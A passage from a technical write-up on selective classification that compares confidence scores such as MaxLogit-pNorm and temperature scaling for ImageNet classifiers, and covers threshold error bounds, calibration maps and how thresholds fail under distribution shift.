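MaxLogit-pNorm removed 62% of EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC and raised its AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. The classifier can now reach 2% error at 55.3% coverage, fairly close to the 61.9% of ViT-L/16-384, the best ranker of the 523 classifiers surveyed. Its results varied by only 0.002 to 0.004 between splits, far less than the gain.

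In the last column, losses and gains of 0.01 or less count as zero, so MaxLogit-pNorm's average of 0.069 includes many zeros. Over only the 58 classifiers with considerable gains, the average would be about 0.10. The averages are also slightly too high, because they are calculated as if the user goes back to the MSP exactly when the test images show no gain. A real user has only the tuning set to go by and will sometimes choose wrongly.

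The repair also changes which classifier looks best. ResNeXt-101 (the 32x8d version) is 82.8% accurate and MNASNet 1.0 is 73.5% accurate, yet their AURCs with the MSP were nearly the same, at 0.081 and 0.080. Tuning lowered ResNeXt-101's AURC to 0.041 but left MNASNet 1.0's at 0.080. After tuning, ranking all 84 classifiers by AURC or by coverage at a required accuracy gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

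Some of that agreement arises because AURC depends on accuracy, but NAURC also tended to be better for the more accurate classifiers after repair. Anyone choosing among ImageNet classifiers for selective classification can therefore start with the most accurate one and repair its score. Comparing them by their MSP curves would have ruled out several of the best.

### When to keep the MSP

VGG16 shows why step 5 is included. No score in the table improves meaningfully on VGG16's MSP, and MaxLogit-pNorm worsens the NAURC by 0.018. For SqueezeNet 1.0, it would worsen the NAURC even more, from 0.234 to 0.275.

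TS-AURC has a safeguard against this because its grid includes T = 1, which gives the MSP. No value of p turns MaxLogit-pNorm into the MSP, so Cattelan and Silva add the MSP as a candidate and call this the MSP fallback.

Architecture does not reliably predict whether the fallback will apply. ResNet-34 did better with its MSP, while the correction lowered the NAURC of ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, from 0.322 to 0.168. Xia and colleagues got both outcomes from a single architecture by training it with and without label smoothing.

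The cut-off of 0.01 is a convention. Cattelan and Silva note that gains below 0.003 are invisible on a plotted curve, and MaxLogit-pNorm performed best at every cut-off they tried. With a small tuning set, though, a gain of 0.01 or more can easily be due to chance, partly because p was chosen to maximize the gain. A simple safeguard is to choose p on one half of the tuning set, measure the gain on the other half, and then swap the halves and repeat.

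A paired bootstrap estimates the remaining noise. Gogulapati drew 2,000 random resamples of the test images and compared the scores on each one. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread, had an AUROC 0.0003 higher than the MSP's. The 95% interval for this difference ran from −0.00002 to 0.0007, so the true difference could well be zero and is no reason to replace the MSP.

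### How many labelled examples the fit needs

Cattelan and Silva repeated the benchmark with smaller tuning sets. The table shows the average gain in NAURC over the MSP, computed as before.

| Score | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin (nothing to fit) | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| TS-NLL | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| TS-AURC | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| MSP-pNorm | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
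| MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.067 |

With 500 images, or one for every two classes, MaxLogit-pNorm keeps about 98% of its gain. TS-AURC loses a tenth of its gain and drops below the logit margin, so it would be better not to fit a temperature with so few images. MSP-pNorm, which fits both p and a temperature, loses a seventh of its gain, and its results vary about five times as much between splits as those of MaxLogit-pNorm.

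This is probably because MaxLogit-pNorm chooses among only 11 values of p, while temperature scaling chooses among 300 values of T. With fewer candidates, a poor value is less likely to be selected by chance.

It may not be necessary to fit p at all. Using the same p for all 84 classifiers gave these average gains:

| p | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.064 |

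Setting p to 5 or 6 does as well as fitting it on 1,000 images. With very few labels, it therefore makes sense to set p to 5 and use the labels only to decide between this score and the MSP. This result is for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and may not hold for a classifier with 10.

The number of errors in the tuning set probably matters more than the number of images. Even the most accurate of the 84 classifiers, at 88.6%, makes about 57 errors on 500 images. A classifier that is 98% accurate would need nearly 2,900 images to make as many. Cattelan and Silva also report that fewer than 100 images were enough for a VGG19 on CIFAR-100, but that network also made many errors.

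### More flexible corrections

Fitting one number helps a lot, so fitting two or three might help more. Cattelan and Silva tested several earlier methods, most of them designed for calibration, and fitted them all to AURC to make the comparison fair.

Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the MSP at a fitted temperature with the ordinary MSP:

score = w₁ × MSP(T) + w₂ × MSP(1) + w₃ / C

The last term is the same for every input, so it can't affect their order. The other two terms gave an average gain of 0.058, no better than temperature scaling alone.

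Entropy-based temperature scaling gives each input its own temperature, calculated from the entropy of its softmax outputs:

T = log(1 + exp(b + w × log H))

Here H is the entropy divided by the number of classes, and b and w are the parameters to fit. The average gain was 0.063 with 5,000 tuning images and 0.059 with 1,000. At both sizes, this was better than a single temperature but worse than MaxLogit-pNorm, even though the search covered about 80,000 combinations of b and w.

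A third method, by Boursinos and Koutsoukos, combines the two largest softmax outputs using two fitted weights. It gained only 0.039. Cattelan and Silva left out methods with many parameters, because AURC has no useful gradient and a grid search over many parameters is impractical. One of those methods might still do better if someone found a way to fit it to the order of the predictions.

Adding a new source of information can also make the score worse. Gogulapati measured how far each image's internal features lay from the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class, then used logistic regression to combine this distance with the MSP and the entropy. The AUROC fell from 0.924 with just the MSP and entropy to 0.881 with all three. Of the 10,000 test images, the 5,000 most trusted included 8 errors when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by the three-part score.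 The test used one network and a crude measure of distance, so a better measure might help. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting may be partly responsible, since logistic regression maximizes likelihood rather than the quality of the ranking.

### Setting a threshold with an error bound

Suppose that 1,000 predictions in the threshold set pass a certain threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate at that threshold could be higher. If the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels, the number of errors among the accepted predictions follows a binomial distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves. The upper limit on the true rate is then the value of b that solves

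Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to e

where n is the number of accepted predictions, e is the number of errors among them, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, and δ is the acceptable chance that the limit is too low. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. Statistical software gives it directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and n − e.

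With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted predictions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.7%. If the true error rate were 1.7%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer errors would be only about 5%. At the same observed rate of 1%, the limit would be 4.7% for 100 accepted predictions and 1.2% for 10,000.

Simpler formulas exist, but they give much looser limits. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific question answering, uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that error estimates become unstable when few predictions are accepted. For 10 errors in 1,000, the one-sided version of that inequality gives a limit of 4.9%, nearly three times the exact limit.

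A small sample is weak evidence of a low error rate, even if it contains no errors. Showing that the true error rate is at most 5%, with δ = 0.05, requires at least 59 accepted predictions, all correct. Showing that it is at most 1% requires at least 299.

This matters for figures such as EfficientNet-V2-XL's 55.3% coverage at 2% error, which comes from a curve drawn on the test images. At that coverage, about 553 images in a threshold set of 1,000 would pass. The upper limit on the error rate stays below 2% only if at most 5 of those are wrong, but a true error rate of 2% would produce about 11 errors. Guaranteeing 2% error from 1,000 images therefore requires a stricter threshold, which lowers coverage.

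### Trying several thresholds

In practice, people try many thresholds and take the loosest one that passes. The 5% risk that the limit is too low then applies to each threshold separately, and the search tends to select thresholds that passed by chance. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) searches this way, so it claims no overall guarantee for the threshold it selects.

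*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as multiple testing, where the standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest way is to fix the thresholds in advance and divide δ by their number. With 21 thresholds, the upper limit on the error rate, given 10 errors in 1,000, rises from 1.7% to about 2.3%. The thresholds can be evenly spaced quantiles of the scores on separate data, which doesn't need labels.

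Gogulapati compared five scores at 21 thresholds with three sizes of threshold set, and so divided δ by 315. At the chosen MSP threshold, 15 of 845 accepted images were wrong. The upper limit on the error rate was 4.04%, but would have been 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance. For a target of 5%, the share of test images the system could answer rose from 70.8% with 250 labelled images to 80.4% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. With 250, a threshold could pass only if it accepted at least 171 images and hardly any were wrong. No threshold passed for the three-part score that included the distance.

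The same approach makes it possible to choose p and the threshold on a single set when labels are scarce. Eleven values of p with 21 thresholds each make 231 combinations. Dividing δ by 231 covers them all but raises the limit for each.

Other methods reduce the loss from correcting for multiple tests. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on abstention by language models, tests thresholds in a fixed order from strict to loose and stops at the first failure. A single sequence like this does not require dividing δ. But the strictest thresholds accept very few examples, so a sequence that starts with them may stop immediately. The method therefore starts from several points and divides δ only by the number of starting points.

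Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a binary search instead. It tries about 13 thresholds for 5,000 examples, and they divide δ by that number. This is not quite strict enough, because the results at each step determine which threshold comes next, so fixing the thresholds in advance is safer. Their published limits on the error rate also look too low. On CIFAR-10, they report a limit of 0.99% that should fail only once in a thousand times, based on about 31 errors in 3,900 accepted images. If the true rate were 0.99%, a count that low would turn up roughly one time in eight. Their own formula gives a limit of at least 1.3%.

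If no threshold passes, the system should abstain on everything. Gogulapati reports the error rate as undefined in that case. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation* records it as zero, which could make a system that never answers look perfect in a table of error rates.

All these limits apply to the average error rate on future inputs from the same source as the threshold set. They don't guarantee anything about any single prediction, and they no longer hold if the inputs change.

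### Common mistakes

- **Tuning on the test data.** The reported gain is then too large, especially if the test set is small or the method has many settings to try.
- **Tuning on the training data.** A network makes few errors on examples it has learned, and they may be unlike its errors on new ones. If there is no other labelled data, take the tuning examples out before training. Cattelan and Silva did this with 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 500 for Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs.
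- **Splitting related examples between the sets.** Pixels from the same photograph resemble each other, so Xia and colleagues divided their street scenes by image, with 100 for tuning and 400 for testing. The binomial limit also assumes independent examples, and 5,000 pixels from one image are worth far fewer than 5,000 independent ones.
- **Keeping the old threshold.** An MSP of 0.9 and a normalised score of 0.9 have nothing to do with each other. The threshold has to be set again after any change to p, T or the network.
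- **Fitting the temperature to likelihood by default.** Standard temperature-scaling routines do this, and in the benchmark it cost more than a third of the gain available from fitting to AURC.

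## When the score must also be a probability

A system that only has to decide when to abstain needs its scores only to be in the right order, but their scale matters once someone reads a score as a percentage or calculates with it. For example, Chow's rule is to answer when the probability of being right is at least 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. The loss from abstaining may vary from case to case. If c is 0.05 by day and 0.20 at night, when fewer specialists are on duty, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.80. A calibrated probability can be compared directly with any such threshold, while an uncalibrated score needs labelled data to find the equivalent cutoff for each one.

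### Why a better order can come with a worse scale

AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so minimizing it can lead to a temperature at which the scores are poor estimates of the probability of being right. In the earlier example with equal numbers of A-type inputs (60% right) and B-type inputs (40% right), T = 0.5 is one of the temperatures with the lowest AURC. But it gives MSPs of 0.9997 for A and 0.881 for B, far above the true accuracies, and an ECE of 0.44.

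Fitting the temperature by maximum likelihood gives T = 0.997 and MSPs of 0.649 for A and 0.673 for B. The ECE is now only 0.16, but the less accurate B-type predictions rank above A-type ones.

The same trade-off appears in the averages for the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested:

| Score | Average ECE | Average gain in NAURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.131 | – |
| TS-NLL | 0.030 | 0.037 |
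| TS-AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| MSP-pNorm | 0.108 | 0.068 |

TS-NLL removes more than three-quarters of the calibration error but improves ranking the least. MSP-pNorm improves ranking the most but hardly improves calibration. Its ECE also varied by 0.049 between random splits of the data, compared with 0.003 for TS-AURC, probably because many values of its temperature τ give nearly the same ranking, so a small change in the tuning set can change τ a lot. Cattelan and Silva found that MSP-pNorm can make an underconfident classifier overconfident.

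The table omits MaxLogit-pNorm because its output is not a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The centred logits sum to zero, so the largest is never negative, and it never exceeds their p-norm for any p above 0. Dividing it by the p-norm therefore gives a score between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula ties that score to accuracy. If the logits for 1,000 classes were random noise from a normal distribution, about one prediction in a thousand would be right, but the score with p = 5 would be about 0.56.

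### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* tested whether methods known to improve calibration also help separate correct predictions from errors. Zhu and colleagues extended the experiments in 2024. Between them, the two papers used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to test temperature scaling and several changes to training: mixup, label smoothing, focal loss, a penalty on the size of the logits, and CS-KD, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs to examples of the same class. Most of the methods either made no difference to the separation or made it worse.

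The table shows the AUROC of two networks on CIFAR-10, from the earlier paper.

| Training | WideResNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Focal loss | 0.919 | 0.913 |
| Mixup | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Logit penalty | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| CS-KD | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| Label smoothing | 0.853 | 0.860 |

Some of the methods did less harm on CIFAR-100, as the earlier results for mixup and focal loss showed.

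Temperature scaling was the only calibration method in these tests that doesn't change the network's weights. With three networks on each of the two CIFAR datasets, fitting T on validation data lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by 0.002 to 0.018. Even fitting T on the test data, which gives the method an unfair advantage, raised the AUROC by less than 0.003.

Galil and colleagues probably found gains on ImageNet, rather than these losses, because their networks needed the opposite correction. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1, and Galil and colleagues also saw losses at such temperatures. But *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet classifiers are mostly underconfident, which calls for a temperature below 1.

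### One map per class, or one for all

Le-Coz and colleagues compared two ways of applying two-class methods, such as histogram binning and isotonic regression, to classifiers with more than two classes. The usual way fits a separate map for each class. The alternative fits a single map from the MSP to the chance that the prediction is right, whatever the class. The table shows the ECE on ImageNet, averaged over the networks in each family.

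| Correction | EfficientNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Vector scaling | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Isotonic regression, one map per class | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Isotonic regression, single map | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Histogram binning, one map per class | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| Histogram binning, single map | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Separate maps for each class do badly because each has too few positive examples to learn from. With 25,000 labelled images and 1,000 classes, each map gets about 25.

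Separate maps can also change the predictions. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 and "dog" 0.45. If the map for cats lowers 0.50 to 0.40 and the map for dogs leaves 0.45 unchanged, the prediction becomes "dog". Le-Coz and colleagues found that these changes often reduced accuracy. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier for the logits, carries the same risk. It also overfitted on ImageNet, as did Dirichlet calibration, a regularized form of matrix scaling. A single map can't change the prediction, because it applies only after the classifier has chosen a class.

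Histogram binning with a single map had the lowest ECE, and Le-Coz and colleagues recommend it for calibration. For ranking predictions, they recommend temperature scaling or isotonic regression instead, because a user who abstains needs a score with continuous values. Rabanser and Papernot summarize the same paper's AUROC results as showing that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently made the ranking worse.

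### Order first, then scale

A single map offers a way to get both the order and the scale right:

1. Choose the score by AURC on the tuning set, as in the previous section.
2. Run the classifier on fresh labelled examples, and record each prediction's score and whether it was right.
3. Fit one increasing function from the score to the observed accuracy.
4. Report the function's output as the probability, and check its calibration on the test set.

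This is sound because a strictly increasing function does not change the risk-coverage curve from step 1. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relies on the same fact. It proposes two calibration methods but tests only one on abstention, because the other does not change the ranking.

Calibration works less well on a badly ordered score, as the A-type and B-type inputs show. The last column is the error rate when the system answers half of the inputs.

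| Score | A-type (60% right) | B-type (40% right) | ECE | Brier score | Errors at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 0.997 (TS-NLL) | 0.649 | 0.673 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 60% |
| MSP, T = 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 40% |
| TS-NLL, then an increasing map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| MSP at T = 0.5, then an increasing map | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 40% |

With TS-NLL, the B-type inputs have the higher score but the lower accuracy. An increasing map can't reverse that order, so the best such map gives both types 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining. If the order is corrected first, the map gives each type its true accuracy.

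The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For a group of predictions that share a confidence s and have accuracy a, it equals

(s − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second, the refinement error, is what remains after perfect calibration. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use such scores to compare dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They point out that no post-hoc map can reduce the refinement error, and that a map that merges different inputs can increase it. In the table, merging the two types raises the refinement error from 0.24 to 0.25, an increase that ECE doesn't show.

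The Brier score is still no substitute for AURC. Refinement error depends only on whether the score tells the two types apart, so both temperatures in the table have a refinement error of 0.24, even though one puts the predictions in the wrong order. This is also why temperature scaling can improve a ranking without adding information. It keeps all the information in the full set of softmax outputs but changes how much of it the largest output reflects.

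*Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts from calibrated confidences and looks for differences in risk between predictions with the same confidence, such as the A-type and B-type inputs that both get 0.5. This can recover some of the order, but only if another signal distinguishes the tied predictions. Someone who still has the logits can avoid the problem by choosing the better score first.

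### Choosing the increasing map

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It works up from the lowest score and merges neighbours whenever the higher-scoring one is less accurate. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the 8th and 10th ranked were wrong. The 10th gets 0. The 9th is right but the 8th is wrong, so they merge and both get 0.5. The top seven are all right and get 1.

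A probability of 1 based on seven examples is far too confident, and the top seven predictions are now tied. The simplest solution is to keep the original score for abstaining and use the mapped value only as the displayed probability.

The merging does not harm the ranking on the fitting data. AUROC rises there from 0.94 to 0.97, because the merged pair was in the wrong order and a tie counts as half correct. New data may not have errors in the same places, so the gain may not carry over.

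Centred isotonic regression replaces the steps with sloping lines, which removes most of the ties. It did better than standard isotonic regression in the tests by Berta and colleagues. More generally, smooth maps beat those based on bins, which often improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score.

Platt scaling is a smooth alternative. Applied to the confidence score, it fits a logistic curve with only two numbers, a multiplier and a shift. The curve is strictly increasing if the multiplier is positive. The shift can't change any predictions here because the class is already fixed. Platt scaling on the logits was among the three best two-class methods in *CalArena*, and all three fit similar logistic curves. However, those experiments calibrated the probability of a class, and a normalised score may need a differently shaped curve.

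MaxLogit-pNorm scores tend to crowd near 1, which is awkward for a logistic curve. Using −log R as the curve's input spreads them out without changing their order, where R = score^(−p) − 1 is the combined contribution of the other classes. With p = 5, the scores of inputs A and B go from 0.9999 and 0.916 to about 8.1 and 0.6. Cattelan and Silva did not test this transformation, so it is worth comparing the fitted curve with the observed accuracy in a few score ranges.

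### How much data the map needs

The amount of data needed depends mostly on how flexible the map is. If the true accuracy in a bin is 90%, an estimate from 100 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 900 examples. With 15 equally filled bins, the totals are 1,500 and 13,500. Platt scaling uses every example to fit the same two numbers, so a few hundred can be enough if they include a reasonable number of errors.

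When there are few examples, using fewer bins is better than leaving them thinly filled. Gupta and Ramdas show this in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), where they calibrated a random forest on data with some very rare classes. When every class had the same number of bins, calibration was much worse for the rare ones. Using fewer bins improved calibration but made the probabilities less specific.

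The map from score to probability should not be fitted on the examples used to select p. It can be fitted on the examples used to set the thresholds if those thresholds apply to the original score, because the error bound then doesn't depend on the map.

The map gives a probability only for the predicted class. A hospital that weighs the harms of several possible diseases needs a probability for each one, so it must calibrate the full softmax output separately. Temperature scaling fitted by likelihood is the safe choice because it never changes the predicted class. In the vision tests by Berta and colleagues, a regularized form of matrix scaling did best, beating about 95% of the competing methods in an average experiment. But it can change the predicted class because it is a general linear correction.

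### Fitting the correction only where the system answers

A system that abstains doesn't need good probabilities for the inputs it rejects. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore train a small network together with a Platt or temperature correction. The network uses the classifier's internal features to select which inputs to reject, and the correction is fitted to the inputs that remain.

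Rejecting inputs and scaling by temperature can work better together than either does alone, because one temperature may not suit every input. Zollo and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary inputs and outliers need temperatures of opposite sign, so no single temperature can calibrate both groups. Rejection alone also fails, because it doesn't change the confidence of the inputs that remain. In this case, rejecting the outliers and fitting the temperature to the rest brings the calibration error to zero.

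They tested the method on tissue images from breast cancer patients, with 1,000 labelled examples, and on ImageNet, with 2,000. At four coverages between 75% and 90%, it had a lower calibration error than every ordinary recalibration method in seven of the eight comparisons. Recalibrating with a more flexible model, a network the same size as the selector, gave an ECE of 0.26 on ImageNet, about ten times that of the other methods.

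However, selecting which inputs to accept based on calibration can reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups of predictions both have a confidence of 0.7, but one is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. A selector trained for calibration will reject the more accurate group because its confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

Zollo and colleagues saw such a loss on RxRx1, a set of cell images with 1,139 possible genetic treatments, where the test images came from different experimental batches. The table shows averages over coverages from 50% to 100%, except in the first row, where the classifier answers every input.

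| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, no abstaining | 0.055 | 27.4% |
| Temperature scaling, reject low confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% |
| Selective recalibration | 0.039 | 21.8% |

Selective recalibration gave the best probabilities, but its answers were less accurate than if the system had answered every input. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it improved both the probabilities and the accuracy compared with answering every input, but rejecting low-confidence inputs gave higher accuracy (55.3% against 50.0%).

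For most systems that abstain to avoid errors, it is safer to use a simpler version of the idea, which sets the threshold on the corrected score first and then fits the increasing map only to predictions above it. The system still uses the score to decide what to answer, and a map with only two parameters no longer has to fit the rejected cases as well. But this leaves fewer labelled examples for the fit, and at high thresholds very few of them are errors.

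## Whether the repair holds when the data change

Most of the results so far come from tuning and test data from the same source. A classifier in use may receive photographs from a new camera, data from patients at another hospital, or images of objects that belong to none of its classes. The corrected score could then lose its advantage over the MSP, or rank predictions worse than before. Even if neither happens, the old threshold may let through more errors than it was set to allow.

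### Gains on new and corrupted images

Cattelan and Silva tested their corrections on two variants of ImageNet. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. ImageNet-C contains copies of the validation images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They tuned every score on 5,000 clean images only and excluded the corrupted copies of those images from the test.

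On ImageNetV2, MaxLogit-pNorm improved the NAURC of the 84 classifiers by about as much as it had on clean images, so the value of p chosen on clean images still worked. The coverage figures in the table are for a ResNet-50 that is 80.8% accurate on clean images, and they give the largest share of images it can answer while keeping that accuracy. The last row is the most coverage a perfect ranking could give, which is the accuracy on the new images divided by 80.8%.

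| | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 69.8% | 58.9% |
| Coverage with the MSP | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| Coverage with TS-AURC | 76.2% | 55.9% |
| Coverage with MaxLogit-pNorm | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Coverage with a perfect ranking | 86.3% | 72.9% |

MaxLogit-pNorm closes about 25% of the gap between the MSP and a perfect ranking on ImageNetV2, and about 30% on the corrupted images. The fitted temperature gives no gain on ImageNetV2 and a little over half of MaxLogit-pNorm's gain on the corrupted images.

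These coverages are optimistic in that they come from risk-coverage curves drawn on the new images, where finding the right threshold requires labels. A threshold set on clean images could give a different accuracy.

### Ranking gets worse along with accuracy

After correction, the classifiers' NAURC on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.983 with their NAURC on the original images. Classifiers that ranked their predictions better than others did on the original images generally did so on the new ones too. But NAURC was worse on the new images for all of them.

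Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the drop in accuracy. Even on clean images, less accurate classifiers tend to have a worse NAURC after correction. The results on the new images follow the same pattern, as do those of six classifiers, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-Large, on ImageNet-C. So a network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% should rank about as well as one that is 70% accurate on clean images. This correlation doesn't rule out a kind of change that damages the ranking more than the accuracy.

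Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic after testing on CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17, which tests a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would give. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs, and that classifiers become confidently wrong.

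The two sets of results are consistent. Both show the gap between classifiers and a perfect ranking growing when the data change. But Rabanser and Papernot measure this gap without adjusting for accuracy, so it can grow simply because the classifier makes more errors. Their curves can't show how much of the growth comes from worse ranking.

They also didn't test any score based on normalised logits. Such a score would have been useless on Camelyon17, which has only two classes.

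Their conclusion about abstention is too strong for the ResNet-50 in the table, which restored its accuracy from 58.9% to 80.8% by rejecting 41% of the corrupted images. Some networks fail worse, such as the label-smoothed ones that were highly confident about drawings they misclassified.

### Why an old threshold can fail

The error rate above a threshold depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the score ranks them. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, and these shares stay the same on new data while the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The table shows the result for 1,000 inputs.

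| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong predictions | 100 | 300 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 810 | 630 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Coverage | 83% | 69% |
| Error rate among the answers | 2.4% | 8.7% |

If the scores of correct and wrong predictions each keep the same distribution, the AUROC doesn't change, but the error rate more than triples. Coverage also falls, which doesn't protect against these errors, though it might make the system look more cautious. A stricter threshold that accepts 70% of correct predictions and 4% of wrong ones would bring the error rate back to 2.4%, but coverage would fall to 50%.

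A threshold can also fail because the scores drift. If a new camera made every logit 1.5 times as large, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become 3, 1.5 and 0, and the MSP would rise from 0.67 to 0.79. The prediction would then pass a threshold of 0.75, even if the order of the predictions stayed the same. The logit margin would rise too, from 1 to 1.5. MaxLogit-pNorm would not change, but real changes in the data are unlikely to multiply all the logits equally.

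Calibration can deteriorate a lot when the data change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a network on two collections of handwritten and photographed digits. The network's ECE was 0.015 on those two collections and 0.162 on a third. A probability fitted by the methods of the previous section needs checking on new data as much as a threshold does.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a threshold failure in a system that sorts users' requests by intent. The target was for at least 90% of accepted predictions to be correct. Only 75.3% were correct when requests that fitted none of the known intents made up 30% of the traffic, compared with about 6% in the original data.

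Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, simulated 1,024 settings in which the inputs changed and the system had to meet limits on both error rate and coverage. One method, which is not guaranteed to meet both limits after such a change, clearly broke at least one in 662 of the settings.

A threshold chosen before the data change sometimes keeps the error rate about the same afterward. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered questions about videos after seeing either 18 frames or 6. With the same threshold, its error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The 6-frame error rate comes from only 161 answers, so its standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, and a moderate change in the true rate could have gone unnoticed. Even if the error rate did hold,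 the model rejected more questions, which would mean more work for whoever handles them.

### Setting the threshold again

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labelled examples can still be used by giving them different weights. This kind of change is called covariate shift. Each example's weight w is the frequency of such inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. The estimated error rate at a threshold is then

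Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

where the sums run over the accepted examples and e_i is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For example, if night photographs go from 10% of the data to 50%, each labelled night photograph gets a weight of 5 and each day photograph a weight of 5/9. The exact binomial limit no longer applies to these weighted counts, and a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the estimate.

The weights are easy to find when the change is as simple as day and night, but for images or text in general they have to be estimated. Liu and colleagues found that their method could guarantee both limits in 583 of the 1,024 settings when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It broke no limit in either case, but with estimated weights it gave a guarantee too rarely to be of much practical use.

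Weighting also can't correct a loss of accuracy on inputs that look the same as before. Priye and colleagues simulated both situations. When unfamiliar requests became more common, weighting with the true proportions brought the share of correct predictions back to 93.5%, at 45.5% coverage. When the inputs stayed the same but the outcomes changed, the weights contained no useful information and only new labels helped. After a 5% change in outcomes, resetting the threshold with new labels brought the share of correct predictions to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the system abstained on everything.

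Waiting for a monitor to detect a change is also risky. With 2,000 checks, one monitor detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

New labels seem more useful than old ones for this purpose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved a threshold from one set of multiple-choice questions to another. Adding the old labelled questions to the new ones did no better than using the same number of new ones alone.

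If the conditions are known in advance, each can have its own threshold. But *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser scanners, warns that a subset's guarantee is not very informative when the subset contains few examples.

Since the choice of p carried over well to ImageNetV2, refitting p matters less than resetting the threshold, and it makes sense to use scarce new labels for the threshold first. The same labels can also be used to check whether the corrected score still beats the MSP.

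### Inputs from classes the network never saw

If a classifier of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a car, any class it predicts will be wrong, so the system should abstain. Much research treats recognizing such inputs as a separate task, in which the score has to distinguish unknown classes from known ones.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that separating unknown classes from known ones is the wrong goal for a system that abstains. The system should reject both inputs from unknown classes and its own mistakes on known classes, and its score doesn't need to distinguish between the two. A detector of unknown classes can improve by giving higher scores to all inputs from known classes, including the misclassified ones that the system should reject.

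They trained a ResNet-50 five times on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine collections of images from other classes. Each AUROC in the table measures how well the confidence score separates correct predictions from one kind of input that should be rejected. The last two columns give the share of those inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions.

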